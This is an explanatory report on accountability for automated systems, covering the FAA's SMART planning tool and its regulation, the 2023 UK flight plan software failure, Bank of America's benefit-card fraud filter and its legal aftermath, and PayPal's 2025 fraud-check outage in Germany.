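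The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says controllers "remain responsible" for keeping aircraft safely separated. If two aircraft get too close, the controller has to act, whatever SMART recommended. But SMART affects how many aircraft a controller has to separate and when they arrive.

Suppose SMART forecasts that a storm will clear an airport by 4 pm, and managers accept its advice to let 20 flights depart in time to land just afterwards. The storm stays for another half hour. Controllers now have to slow, hold or divert 20 aircraft, perhaps while short-staffed. They may keep every aircraft safely apart, but their work is still much harder and riskier than if the flights had waited on the ground. They did not choose the plan, and they can only deal with the results by the time its error is visible.

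It is unclear who would answer for that afternoon. The company supplied the forecast, FAA specialists passed it on, the Command Center distributed it and a local manager accepted it, so each could point to somebody else's review. An investigator who looked only at the last few minutes would find a busy controller, much as the record of a triage error ends with the nurse. The manager may also be unable to judge the recommendation, because a forecast built from 200 streams of data is difficult to check and a long run of good advice could encourage automation bias.

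A log of each forecast, the recommendation, who accepted it and how traffic then moved would help to settle this. In a letter of 9 October, lawmakers asked whether the FAA tracks which recommendations staff accept or override, and whether controllers can override one after local managers have accepted it (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

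Keeping SMART separate from controllers' systems should prevent a crash in SMART from freezing a controller's screen. It does not stop a bad plan from reaching controllers, because people pass the plan from SMART to them. Planning data can also cause widespread disruption even when controllers' own displays are working properly, as the UK flight plan failure of August 2023 showed.

Responsibility for fairness is equally unsettled. Moving a departure by 15 minutes may make passengers miss connections, and the airline that bears the cost may not be the one whose schedule caused the congestion. An arrival manager can limit how many places an aircraft loses. A comparable rule for SMART might cap the delay its advice can impose on one airline in a day, but the FAA mentions no such limit in its public descriptions of the tool.

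### How regulators approve machine learning

Traditional aviation software is easier to approve than machine learning. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test that the code meets it. They can't trace a learned model's prediction that a storm will clear at 4 pm to a line of code. The evidence for approving the model has to come largely from its training data, tests on cases left out of that data and its performance in use.

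A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for AI in federal agencies and lists traffic control systems among the "high-impact" uses. According to the October letter, such systems need testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the transport department had put SMART in this category. The answer is not obvious, since the department can argue that a planning tool does not control traffic. The lawmakers want to see the written decision if the department decided that the rules don't apply or waived any of them.

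Under the FAA's own procedures, the part of the agency that runs air traffic control normally assesses the hazards of a change it introduces and records how it will control them. An "in-service decision" then authorises a new system for operational use. The letter asked whether SMART had gone through both steps and whether anyone had shortened them to meet the launch date. A separate FAA office oversees air traffic operations, but both ultimately report to the same administrator, who has also been SMART's main public advocate.

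The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A system that keeps changing may no longer match the version that regulators tested and approved. The roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It sets a direction for the agency's work but does not set requirements that a product like SMART must meet.

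In Europe, the organisations that provide air traffic control are separate from the authorities that supervise them. A provider must assess the safety of a change to its systems and notify its supervisor, which can review the change before it enters service. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies some of the ground equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft, and other equipment goes through lighter procedures.

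EASA's guidance on machine learning, updated in 2024, divides systems into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work with a person in a team, and level 3 systems act much more independently. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the model on separate data. It also asks them to give users explanations they can act on and to monitor the system in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications, partly to prepare for the EU AI Act.

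As the FAA describes it, SMART would probably be level 1, because it offers recommendations that people can refuse. Even at that level, a developer following EASA's approach would have to show how the model performs in unusual weather and what users should do when conditions fall outside those it was tested in. The American lawmakers asked the FAA for similar evidence, including SMART's performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

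## The UK flight plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, a single valid flight plan stopped FPRSA-R, the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. The software follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. The controllers' radar, radios and screens kept working, but the air traffic company NATS had to restrict flights for seven hours, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

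NATS conducted its own investigation of the failure, and the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### What controllers need from a flight plan

Airlines file flight plans with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol converts each plan to a standard format, adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and sends the result to the countries on the route. In the UK, a message switch called AMS-UK passes the plan to software called FPRSA-R, which extracts the British part of the route and translates it for an older system, NAS. NAS shows controllers the aircraft's type, route and expected times, speeds and heights.

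Radar shows where an aircraft is, but controllers also need to know where it is going. NATS explains in its final report that if a pilot calls and there is no flight data, the controller has to enter the details while keeping other aircraft apart. Some tools that predict conflicts between aircraft also use flight data. Arrival sequencing depends on it too, because predicting a landing time requires knowing the route.

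### Two waypoints called DVL

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. FPRSA-R received it at 8:32 am, four hours before the aircraft was due in UK airspace. The message contained the airline's original route and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. The software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace, using points that appeared in both:

1. It found the entry point, APSOV.
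2. It identified the exit point, SITET, in Eurocontrol's list. The airline had not listed SITET, and did not have to, so the software moved on.
3. It tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, which the airline had not listed either.
4. It tried DVL, which in Eurocontrol's list meant Deauville in France. The airline's route also contained a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles (7,400 km) away.

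The aircraft now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. FPRSA-R could not extract a route, raised a critical exception (an error it had no other way to handle) and disconnected itself from NAS. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same, so both had stopped within 20 seconds.

Over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another, but this failure also required one duplicate to come before UK airspace and the other just after it. The airline also had to have listed the first but neither the second nor the exit point. NATS stresses that FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans without this combination occurring. But those plans covered only five years of traffic, so a one-in-15-million fault can be expected about every five years.

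In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have sent the August 2023 flight plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote the software in 2021 to accommodate new routes in Scotland's upper airspace, and the new version lacked the check that made this possible. NATS had not known that the check existed. A similar plan could therefore have arrived before the rewrite without anyone noticing.

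Both versions also lacked a rule from NATS's design guide that would have made the software ignore the first DVL. Frequentis missed the rule when writing the code. The panel expected the tests to check whether the software did what the design required. Testers can do that without foreseeing the Devil's Lake case, even though, as NATS says, nobody could test every combination of waypoints.

### Why the backup failed too

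The main system and the backup had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. One fault therefore disabled both, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day. If the breakdowns are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. A software fault that appears every five years will stop both computers each time, so it will cause total failure about 550 times as often. The same fault would also stop a third identical computer.

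One remedy is to run different software on the backup. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but told the panel that developing, integrating and proving the safety of a second program was costly. Neither NATS nor Frequentis knew of an air traffic provider that did this for flight plans. A simpler remedy would have been to keep the message that stopped the main system from reaching the backup. Frequentis agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

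### Four hours of data, two hours of use

Controllers still had flight data at 8:32, because NAS always holds data for the next four hours. But that data goes out of date as airlines change routes and aircraft run early or late, and staff now had to enter every change by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 for FPRSA-R at busy times. They had seven terminals but only one printer for incoming messages, which they also had to convert to another format.

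According to NATS, staff can keep up with the changes for only about two hours, however much data the system has stored. After that, NATS has to restrict traffic.

| Time | Repair | Limit on UK flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both systems stop; on-site engineers begin checks | None |
| 9:06 | On-call specialist starts helping remotely | None |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come in | None |
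| 11:00 | – | 360 |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | 360 |
| 11:53 | Engineers contact NATS's design expert | 360 |
| 12:30 | – | 60 |
| 12:39 | Design expert calls Frequentis | 60 |
| 12:58 | Frequentis directs staff to isolate the plan | 60 |
| 13:00 | – | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | – | None |

The limits covered departures from Europe, since NATS could not hold back aircraft already flying or coming from further away. Staff accommodated 365 flights beyond the limits.

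### Six hours to clear one message

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help because AMS-UK kept the plan at the front of its "pending" queue until FPRSA-R confirmed receipt, which it never did. Whenever the two systems reconnected, AMS-UK sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again. Staff had set up a separate "pause" queue to hold back new messages, so they believed no data was getting through. They ruled out a single faulty plan and looked for a more complicated cause.

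Frequentis had built both systems and knew how they worked together. It estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance rather than traffic. None was planned for the public holiday, so the specialist engineer was at home, about an hour and a half away. Staff followed the escalation procedure one step at a time, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

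NATS calculates that without the specialist's journey, staff would have had a solution at 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. This assumes that they would still have called the manufacturer, Frequentis, last. Restoring automatic processing took 108 minutes from that call. If NATS had called Frequentis at 9:06, when it called the specialist, the same work would have ended at 10:54. This estimate is optimistic because NATS's earlier checks helped Frequentis rule out several causes. But even an extra hour of work would have left time to avoid the two tightest restrictions.

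### Who paid

NATS had forecast 7,536 flights in UK airspace that day, but 5,592 operated (NATS, 2023, preliminary report). Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights, and another 575 left almost two hours late on average. The CAA estimates that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. NATS found no safety incidents in the air.

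The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million:

| Who paid | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Airlines | About £65 million |
| Airports | Less than £10 million |
| NATS | About £1.8 million in penalties, plus repairs |
| Passengers | Unknown, probably many millions |
| Tour operators and travel agents | Unknown |

NATS's penalty was therefore about 2% of the total. It was this low partly because the penalty depends on minutes of delay, so a cancelled flight adds nothing to it.

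Passengers could not claim the usual fixed compensation of £110 to £520 because the failure counted as an "extraordinary circumstance" outside the airlines' control. Airlines still had to find them another flight and cover reasonable food and hotel costs, but some did not. One mother stranded abroad with her child spent £900, and the airline offered her only the price of the original flight.

The panel held NATS ultimately accountable for the software's quality and Frequentis partly responsible. On Britain's railways, the track operator reimburses train companies for compensation when it is at fault. The panel considered this arrangement for NATS but rejected it because the bill for one large failure could be out of proportion to the company's revenue. It recommended stronger financial incentives instead.

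### Was stopping the safest choice?

NATS defends the decision to make the software stop. Wrong flight data could mislead a controller about where an aircraft is going. Discarding a plan is also risky, because the aircraft may arrive without any data and later amendments to the plan cannot be applied. The software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so stopping and alerting an engineer seemed safest.

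The panel replied that the system should have quarantined the plan, setting it aside and continuing to run. This position is stronger because quarantine keeps doubtful data without passing it on, and staff had four hours to deal with one plan when they could enter about one a minute. The software could still stop if several plans failed in quick succession, to guard against a wider fault.

NATS told the panel that manual handling was impossible because the error kept the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. But a later test of the 2018 software showed that this was a limitation of the 2021 version. Stopping the software also had risks, since it left controllers dependent on ageing data and manual entry.

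NATS also argued that liability for the costs of disruption might discourage it from restricting flights when safety required. The panel thought safety was too firmly embedded in the law and in NATS's licence and culture for that to happen.

The regulator's own checks also focused on safety. The CAA chose not to audit the 2021 rewrite because it seemed unlikely to create significant safety risks. That judgement was reasonable, but it left a gap in oversight because the CAA did not normally choose systems to audit based on how much air traffic a failure would stop.

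### What had changed by 2026

NATS immediately added filters to catch similar flight plans, and installed a permanent fix on the night of 18–19 September 2023. The conference-call system for updating airlines and airports had also worked badly on the day of the failure, and some regional airports had learned of the failure from BBC News. NATS replaced that system.

The panel made 34 recommendations. The main ones were:

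- **NATS** should review its fallback arrangements, its software testing and its use of different software in backups. It should also match engineers' shifts to traffic and warn airlines earlier.
- **The CAA** should consider lost capacity when choosing systems to audit, and find a way to count cancellations in NATS's incentives.
- **Airlines and airports** should take part in regular rehearsals of major failures and give stranded passengers better help.
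- **The government** should let the CAA demand more information from airlines and act against them without going to court. It should also require airlines to join a dispute resolution scheme.

The CAA (2025) reported that 18 of the 34 recommendations were complete by the end of April 2025. In March 2026, the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026) reported that 32 were complete or built into normal practice and two were awaiting evidence from NATS. In June, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) confirmed that all 34 were complete or part of continuing policy, oversight or practice.

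Not every proposed change is in force. Many of the recommendations only asked an organisation to review or consider something. The proposals for new CAA powers need legislation, which the Department for Transport (2025) promised "when parliamentary time allows". In March 2026 the minister was still promising to explore opportunities for it.

The fix for duplicate waypoints also addresses only one kind of error that can stop FPRSA-R. After learning about the 2018 software, the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure that FPRSA-R could keep running after unforeseen errors, which would be a much more useful safeguard. NATS also plans to replace both FPRSA-R and NAS, but at the time of the review the date had slipped from 2015 to 2030. The staff who know the old systems will have retired by then.

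### The radar failure of July 2025

On 30 July 2025, a radar fault at NATS's Swanwick centre in Hampshire disrupted flights across much of England and Wales. NATS switched to a backup and reduced traffic in the meantime. A government source said the failure lasted around 20 minutes (PA, *Air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem*, 2025), but airlines still cancelled about 150 flights (Insurance Journal, *UK Air-Traffic Outage Caused by Radar Canceled 150 Flights*, 2025).

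Ryanair's chief operating officer, Neal McMahon, criticised NATS for another failure so soon after 2023, according to CAPA's *UK NATS confirms technical issue at Swanwick air traffic control centre*. The backup worked this time, but this is weak evidence about the changes made since 2023, because NATS already used different software for some systems, including radar, and the fault did not involve flight plan processing. The cancellations support the panel's call for earlier warnings to airlines, because even a short interruption can disrupt a full day's schedule.

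## Bank of America's fraud filter, 2020–2021

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Bank of America used an automated filter to reject many customers' reports that someone had stolen money from their unemployment benefit cards. The bank also froze their accounts, which left some of them with no income. Like the British flight plan software, the filter followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Most banks also run more sophisticated systems that check each payment before it goes through, and these too can block honest customers' payments without anyone counting the mistakes.

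### How a payment gets its score

A fraud filter turns the payment details and account history into features, the measurements that a model uses as inputs. Typical features include how the amount compares with the customer's usual spending, how far the terminal is from the last purchase, and whether the device is new. A model, a set of rules or a mixture of the two then produces the risk score in a fraction of a second. For example, a woman who normally withdraws $200 in San Diego might appear to request $1,000 from a cash machine in Los Angeles ten minutes after buying groceries near her home. The score should be high because the amount is five times her usual withdrawal and she could not have made the journey in that time.

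The bank can then approve the payment, challenge the customer to prove their identity (with a code sent to their phone, for example), block the payment or freeze the account, usually with a separate threshold for each. For an honest customer, a challenge takes a few seconds and a block stops one purchase, but a freeze cuts off all the money in the account and sometimes the next wage. A bank should therefore require much stronger evidence before freezing an account than before asking for a code.

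### Why the errors go uncounted

A fraud model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and the fraud labels arrive late. The owner of a stolen card number may not notice the theft until they read a statement. US customers have 60 days from receiving a statement to report an unauthorised transfer, and the bank's investigation can take up to 90 days in some cases. A fraud at the start of a monthly statement period can therefore go unconfirmed for about six months. Until then it counts as legitimate in the data, and a model retrained on recent payments may learn to treat a new kind of theft as normal.

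Wrongly blocked payments are even harder to count. A declined payment leaves no transaction for the customer to dispute. Some customers confirm that the purchase was theirs and try again, but others use a different card or give up. If the bank records the blocked payment as prevented fraud, it is using the filter's decision as evidence that the decision was correct. A bank could get a better count by contacting a random sample of customers whose payments it blocked, or by letting a few flagged payments through at random and accepting some losses.

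The EBA and ECB's fraud statistics cover fraudulent payments but not legitimate ones that banks declined, so they don't include a rate of false declines. Researchers have occasionally measured the problem with a bank's data. In 2018, Roy Wedge and colleagues at MIT reported a test on 1.85 million transactions from a large multinational bank. Their model, which used more features from each card's history, produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. That result is old and comes from one bank, but it suggests that banks can prevent many false alarms by making better use of data they already hold.

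### The cards and the surge in claims

During the pandemic, Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards, which draw on money the state has loaded. Most eligible Californians received their benefits this way. US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and millions of people newly needed benefits. The main account of what followed is the *Consent Order* (2022), issued with the bank's consent by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law.

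Fraud grew with the programme. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, identity thieves targeted honest cardholders, while criminals who had obtained benefits filed false claims to get more money. Someone could withdraw $1,000, report it as stolen and hope to receive it again, and that report would look much like an honest victim's.

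California's cards were also easy to copy. They had only a magnetic stripe until July 2021, although the bank had been putting chips, which are more secure, in its ordinary debit cards since 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025). A thief who copies the stripe at a tampered cash machine and films the customer entering the PIN can withdraw money with a duplicate card.

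Until late September 2020, the bank investigated each report of theft individually. Staff might compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's address or habits, look at the cash machine's camera footage, or contact the customer. Reports surged over the summer, and the bank replaced these checks with the filter.

### Three flags instead of an investigation

If a claim met any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, denied the claim and froze the account. The court has kept much of the filter's design under seal, but it disclosed in its order that the first indicator was a disputed transaction that had required a PIN. Every claim about a cash machine withdrawal therefore met that indicator.

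Such a rule could not separate thefts from false claims, because a cash withdrawal needs a PIN whether the cardholder or a thief makes it. The rule would flag every claim about a cash withdrawal, so if 30% of those claims were false, 30% of the flags would be right. The bank would have got the same result without software by denying every such claim.

Lindsay McClure, one of the cardholders who sued, said a text message alerted her on 30 November 2020 to a $1,003 withdrawal in Los Angeles while she was in El Cajon, about 127 miles away. She said she reported it to the bank the next morning, and its representative told her a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. The bank's letter denying her claim was dated the following day. An investigation might well have upheld the claim, because comparing locations was one of the checks that staff used to make.

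| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2020 | The bank starts using the filter to deny claims and freeze accounts |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | Denials continue, but the bank fails to freeze flagged accounts as it intended |
| About 17 December 2020 | The bank freezes most of the accounts it had missed |
| 18 March 2021 | The bank blocks cards instead of freezing accounts |
| 8 June 2021 | The bank stops relying on the filter alone, when a court injunction takes effect |

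The injunction came more than a year before the regulators' orders of July 2022.

In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts", which it considered unmanageable at that volume. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. Among people the agency classed as wrongly denied, it counted about 188,000 claims that the bank had denied on the filter's result alone. The agency did not report how many claims the filter flagged in total, so the share of denials that were wrong is unknown.

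### Refunds the bank took back

The bank also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid. In California, it reversed more than 11,000 refunds on claims made since April 2020, after telling customers that the money was permanently theirs.

In July 2020, Kuang Ting Chong reported a $1,000 withdrawal he had not made. It was made in a different city from his usual transactions and was about double his typical amount. In a letter of 2 September, the bank confirmed that its refund was permanent. On 4 October it took the $1,000 back, leaving his account overdrawn, and his new benefits went towards the debt. The bank restored the money in December, after he sued.

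The bank had better evidence for the original refund than for the reversal. It had investigated the claim before paying, and the filter added only the fact that a PIN was used. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected such reversals only when a customer asked it to reconsider.

### Getting an account unfrozen

A freeze stopped customers from using the money on their cards and stopped the state from depositing more. The bank's denial letters in California did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a separate letter several days after a freeze, but some customers never received one. McClure found out her account was frozen when a drive-through restaurant declined her card.

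California cardholders could not report a theft online or at a branch. They had to phone a claims department, which had fewer than 300 agents for benefit cardholders nationwide through September 2020. The department closed at night and on Sundays, although the bank advertised help 24 hours a day. Callers waited an average of nearly two hours in May and June 2020, and over an hour that autumn.

To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to verify their identity with the state's Employment Development Department. The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer but had not told it about the filter. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or almost 4,800 per employee. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank therefore relied on an agency that could not keep up with its calls to correct the bank's mistakes.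 The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the press.

Freezes lasted weeks and sometimes months. Some customers missed phone and utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which were better because customers could verify their identity with the bank itself. But the bank continued to deny claims based on the filter's result until June.

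### What the law required

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, a bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. It has ten business days to reach a decision, or up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds the customer within those ten business days. Some cases, such as disputed card purchases in shops, can take up to 90 days, but the extension for card purchases does not cover cash machine transactions.

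The investigation must be reasonable and include a review of the bank's own records. To refuse a refund, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Bank of America's process reversed that burden, because customers received an automatic denial and could then send in evidence and ask the bank to reopen the claim.

The CFPB found these violations:

| What the bank did | Legal finding |
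|---|---|
| Denied claims solely because of the filter | Failure to investigate reasonably, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act |
| Automatically denied claims and froze accounts in California | Unfair practice |
| Took back refunds it had already granted | Abusive practice |
| Obstructed customers who tried to report theft | Unfair practice |
| Missed deadlines for investigations and provisional refunds | Violation of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act |

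A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm. A practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their interests.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to refund the claims it had wrongly denied and pay each affected person a lump sum for the time without access to their money. People with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The bank could exclude people whom the state had found ineligible for benefits. The CFPB expected the redress to total hundreds of millions of dollars.

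The order also prohibits the bank from denying a benefit cardholder's claim or freezing the account based solely on the result of an automated fraud filter. The bank could still use a filter to decide which claims to investigate first, which would have been a sensible use in 2020.

### The bank's defence

Bank of America consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. In court it has described the thefts as "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. Its evidence includes the California state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims as of January 2021. The bank says it could not distinguish legitimate cardholders from criminals.

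The emergency was real, and the rules made the bank's position difficult. If it gave a provisional refund to gain time, a criminal could withdraw the money and disappear. But the law puts the burden of proof on the bank, so it was not entitled to deny every claim just because it could not tell honest claims from false ones. It also had cheaper options than fully investigating every claim. Software could have compared the location of each withdrawal with the customer's address, and staff could have reviewed only the unclear cases.

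The bank also argues that it had no duty to put chips in the cards, because its contract with California required only that they meet a standard for magnetic stripe cards. This is relevant to who was responsible for the thefts, but it does not excuse how the bank treated people who reported them.

Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation* summarises another of the bank's arguments, that the cardholders first accused it of failing to stop fraud and then of being too strict. Both accusations can be true, because a bank that lets a thief withdraw $1,000 and then rejects the victim's report has made a false negative followed by a false positive.

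### Refunds and lawsuits

By late 2025 the bank was telling the court that it had fully repaid what the California cardholders in the lawsuit had claimed. The dispute is now largely about whether they are owed more. The cardholders want triple damages under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the bank argues that people who have been refunded cannot prove the actual damages that a court would multiply. But a refund can come too late to prevent harm such as eviction, and some plaintiffs waited months. Candace Koole, who lost $8,760, got her refund 96 days after she reported the thefts.

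In June 2025 the court certified five classes, groups of cardholders who can sue together. A year later the bank asked it to decertify several of them, citing new evidence of benefits fraud. In August 2026, Judge Gonzalo Curiel denied most of the bank's request for judgment without a trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). More than 100,000 Californians can therefore take their claims to trial, including those for triple and punitive damages. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, a statement from Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms representing the cardholders, quotes the judge as finding genuine issues of fact about whether the bank acted with malice or oppression, which leaves that question for a jury.

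In January 2026, a judge in a similar Nevada case allowed most claims by 123 named plaintiffs to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026). *Who qualifies for the $2 million Bank of America settlement* (Gendron, 2026) describes a separate, much smaller settlement for people who reported unauthorised debit card or cash machine transactions and had their claims denied by the bank.

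Courts may be more lenient when a wrongful denial is an isolated mistake. Casemine's *EFTA’s Bona Fide Error Defense Reaches Factual Investigation Errors* describes a federal appeals court decision of November 2025 in favour of JPMorgan Chase. Chase had wrongly denied a customer's claim, admitted that it had departed from its own policies, and repaid her with interest after she sued. The court accepted Chase's defence that it had made a good-faith error. The decision is not binding precedent. Bank of America would also have more trouble with this defence, because denying these claims was its policy.

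### Federal enforcement since 2025

*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported that the OCC ended its 2022 order against Bank of America in June 2026. The bank may not have met every requirement, since the OCC ends an order not only when a bank has complied in full, but also when the unmet parts are outdated or irrelevant, or when it moves them into a new order (OCC, 2026). Some parts of this order may have been outdated, because the bank's exclusive contract with California ran only until February 2024.

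The CFPB's order runs until July 2027 unless the agency ends it early. The agency's *Bank of America, N.A* page showed no termination in late June 2026.

The CFPB has already ended a similar order against U.S. Bank. In 2023 it found that the bank had frozen unemployment benefit cards without giving customers an adequate way to verify their identities and regain access. The bank had to provide $5.7 million in redress and pay the CFPB a $15 million penalty. In September 2025, according to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association* page, the agency terminated the order and waived any alleged non-compliance. It stated that the bank had made the payments and taken steps to prevent future violations. But the waiver means that the CFPB can no longer penalise the bank for any failure to comply with the order.

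NewsNation's *Trump's CFPB scraps nearly 2 dozen orders on redlining, illegal fees* lists the U.S. Bank order among nearly two dozen that the CFPB has dropped under President Trump. In March 2025 the agency also abandoned a lawsuit accusing Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo of allowing fraud to spread on the payment network Zelle, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Repeat Offender Enforcement Cases* (2025). Banks still have the same legal duty to investigate disputed transfers, but customers now depend more on private lawsuits to enforce it, and these can be slow. Chong sued in November 2020, and the California case was still awaiting trial in August 2026.

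Federal agencies continue to punish banks for missing crime. In October 2026 three of them announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for breaking money laundering and sanctions laws. That is over five times the $225 million it was fined in 2022 for its handling of benefit cards, though the conduct was different and those orders also required refunds. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes unit faulted managers for focusing on resources instead of fixing the problems. When the bank finally lowered the thresholds in its monitoring system, it expected to open twice as many investigations and to need roughly 750 more staff.

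In both cases the bank saved on human investigation. It set its money laundering thresholds so high that investigators saw too few alerts, and its benefits filter denied claims that no investigator had seen. But banks have been fined much more for missing crime than for wrongly freezing accounts, which gives them a reason to freeze accounts more readily.

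## PayPal's missing fraud checks, August 2025

On Monday 25 August 2025, German banks began blocking direct debits from PayPal, the American online payment company, after it sent them debits without its usual fraud checks. PayPal's filter was reportedly barely running or not running at all, whereas Bank of America's had been running but made bad decisions. As a result, fraudulent PayPal debits went through, and the banks then held up legitimate ones as well. In its public statements on the failure, PayPal did not specify whether the checks used fixed rules, machine learning or both.

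### How PayPal takes money from a bank account

In a direct debit, the company that is owed money collects it from the customer's bank account:

1. The customer links a bank account to PayPal and gives PayPal a mandate, which is advance permission to take money from it.
2. The customer buys something online. *PayPal glitch leads to banks blocking billions in direct debits* explains that PayPal then withdraws the money from the bank account.
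3. PayPal screens the debits and sends those that pass to the customers' banks in batches.
4. The bank takes the money from the account, normally without asking the customer.
5. The customer can reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason, or within 13 months if they never gave a mandate.

In the standard European direct debit scheme for consumers, the company collecting the money keeps the mandate, and the customer's bank does not have to check it. A criminal who knows somebody's account number may therefore be able to link it to a new PayPal account and make purchases. PayPal can look for warning signs such as an unfamiliar device or a new delivery address. The victim's bank sees little more than the amount of the debit and the name of the collector, PayPal, which millions of the bank's customers use.

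PayPal has roughly 35 million accounts in Germany. In November 2026, in a separate case about merchant fees, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, noted that PayPal's market share is very high and that many merchants find it hard to do without PayPal. PayPal's fraud filter had thus become a safeguard for the customers of hundreds of banks that neither controlled it nor could see whether it was working.

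### What PayPal confirmed

The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung broke the story on Wednesday 27 August, reporting that PayPal's security system had failed completely or largely late the previous week and that banks had stopped payments worth more than €10 billion. A banking source gave Reuters a vaguer estimate, between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*.

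PayPal at first acknowledged only a "temporary service interruption" affecting certain transactions. It later blamed an error in a system update that had briefly disabled fraud controls, according to *PayPal Glitch Fixed as German Banks Work Through Blocked Debits*, from the news digest Particle.news. The German Savings Banks Association (DSGV) confirmed to the BBC that there had been unauthorised debits, as reported in *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*.

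The consulting firm KPMG published an analysis, *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), that describes the same incident without naming PayPal. KPMG sells fraud prevention services and does not explain where its figures come from.

| | PayPal | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Error in a system update | Technical fault, with no sign so far of human error (KPMG) |
| When the checks failed | 23–24 August | Late in the week (Süddeutsche Zeitung); Friday evening to Monday morning (KPMG) |
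| Customers affected | Well under 5% of those in Germany | Several hundred thousand, directly or indirectly (KPMG) |
| Value of blocked payments | No figure | More than €10 billion (Süddeutsche Zeitung); hundreds of millions to billions (banking source) |

The two estimates of customers affected are compatible, since 5% of 35 million is 1.75 million. The €10 billion is harder to explain. If the average purchase was €50, it would take 200 million debits to reach that sum, or nearly six for every German PayPal account in one weekend. One possible explanation is that, as KPMG reports, some individual debits were for as much as several hundred million euros, which no ordinary shopper would spend. Twenty debits of €300 million would add up to €6 billion, so a few such entries could make up most of the total. The value of the blocked payments is therefore a poor guide to how many people the failure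 affected, and it is not a measure of money lost.

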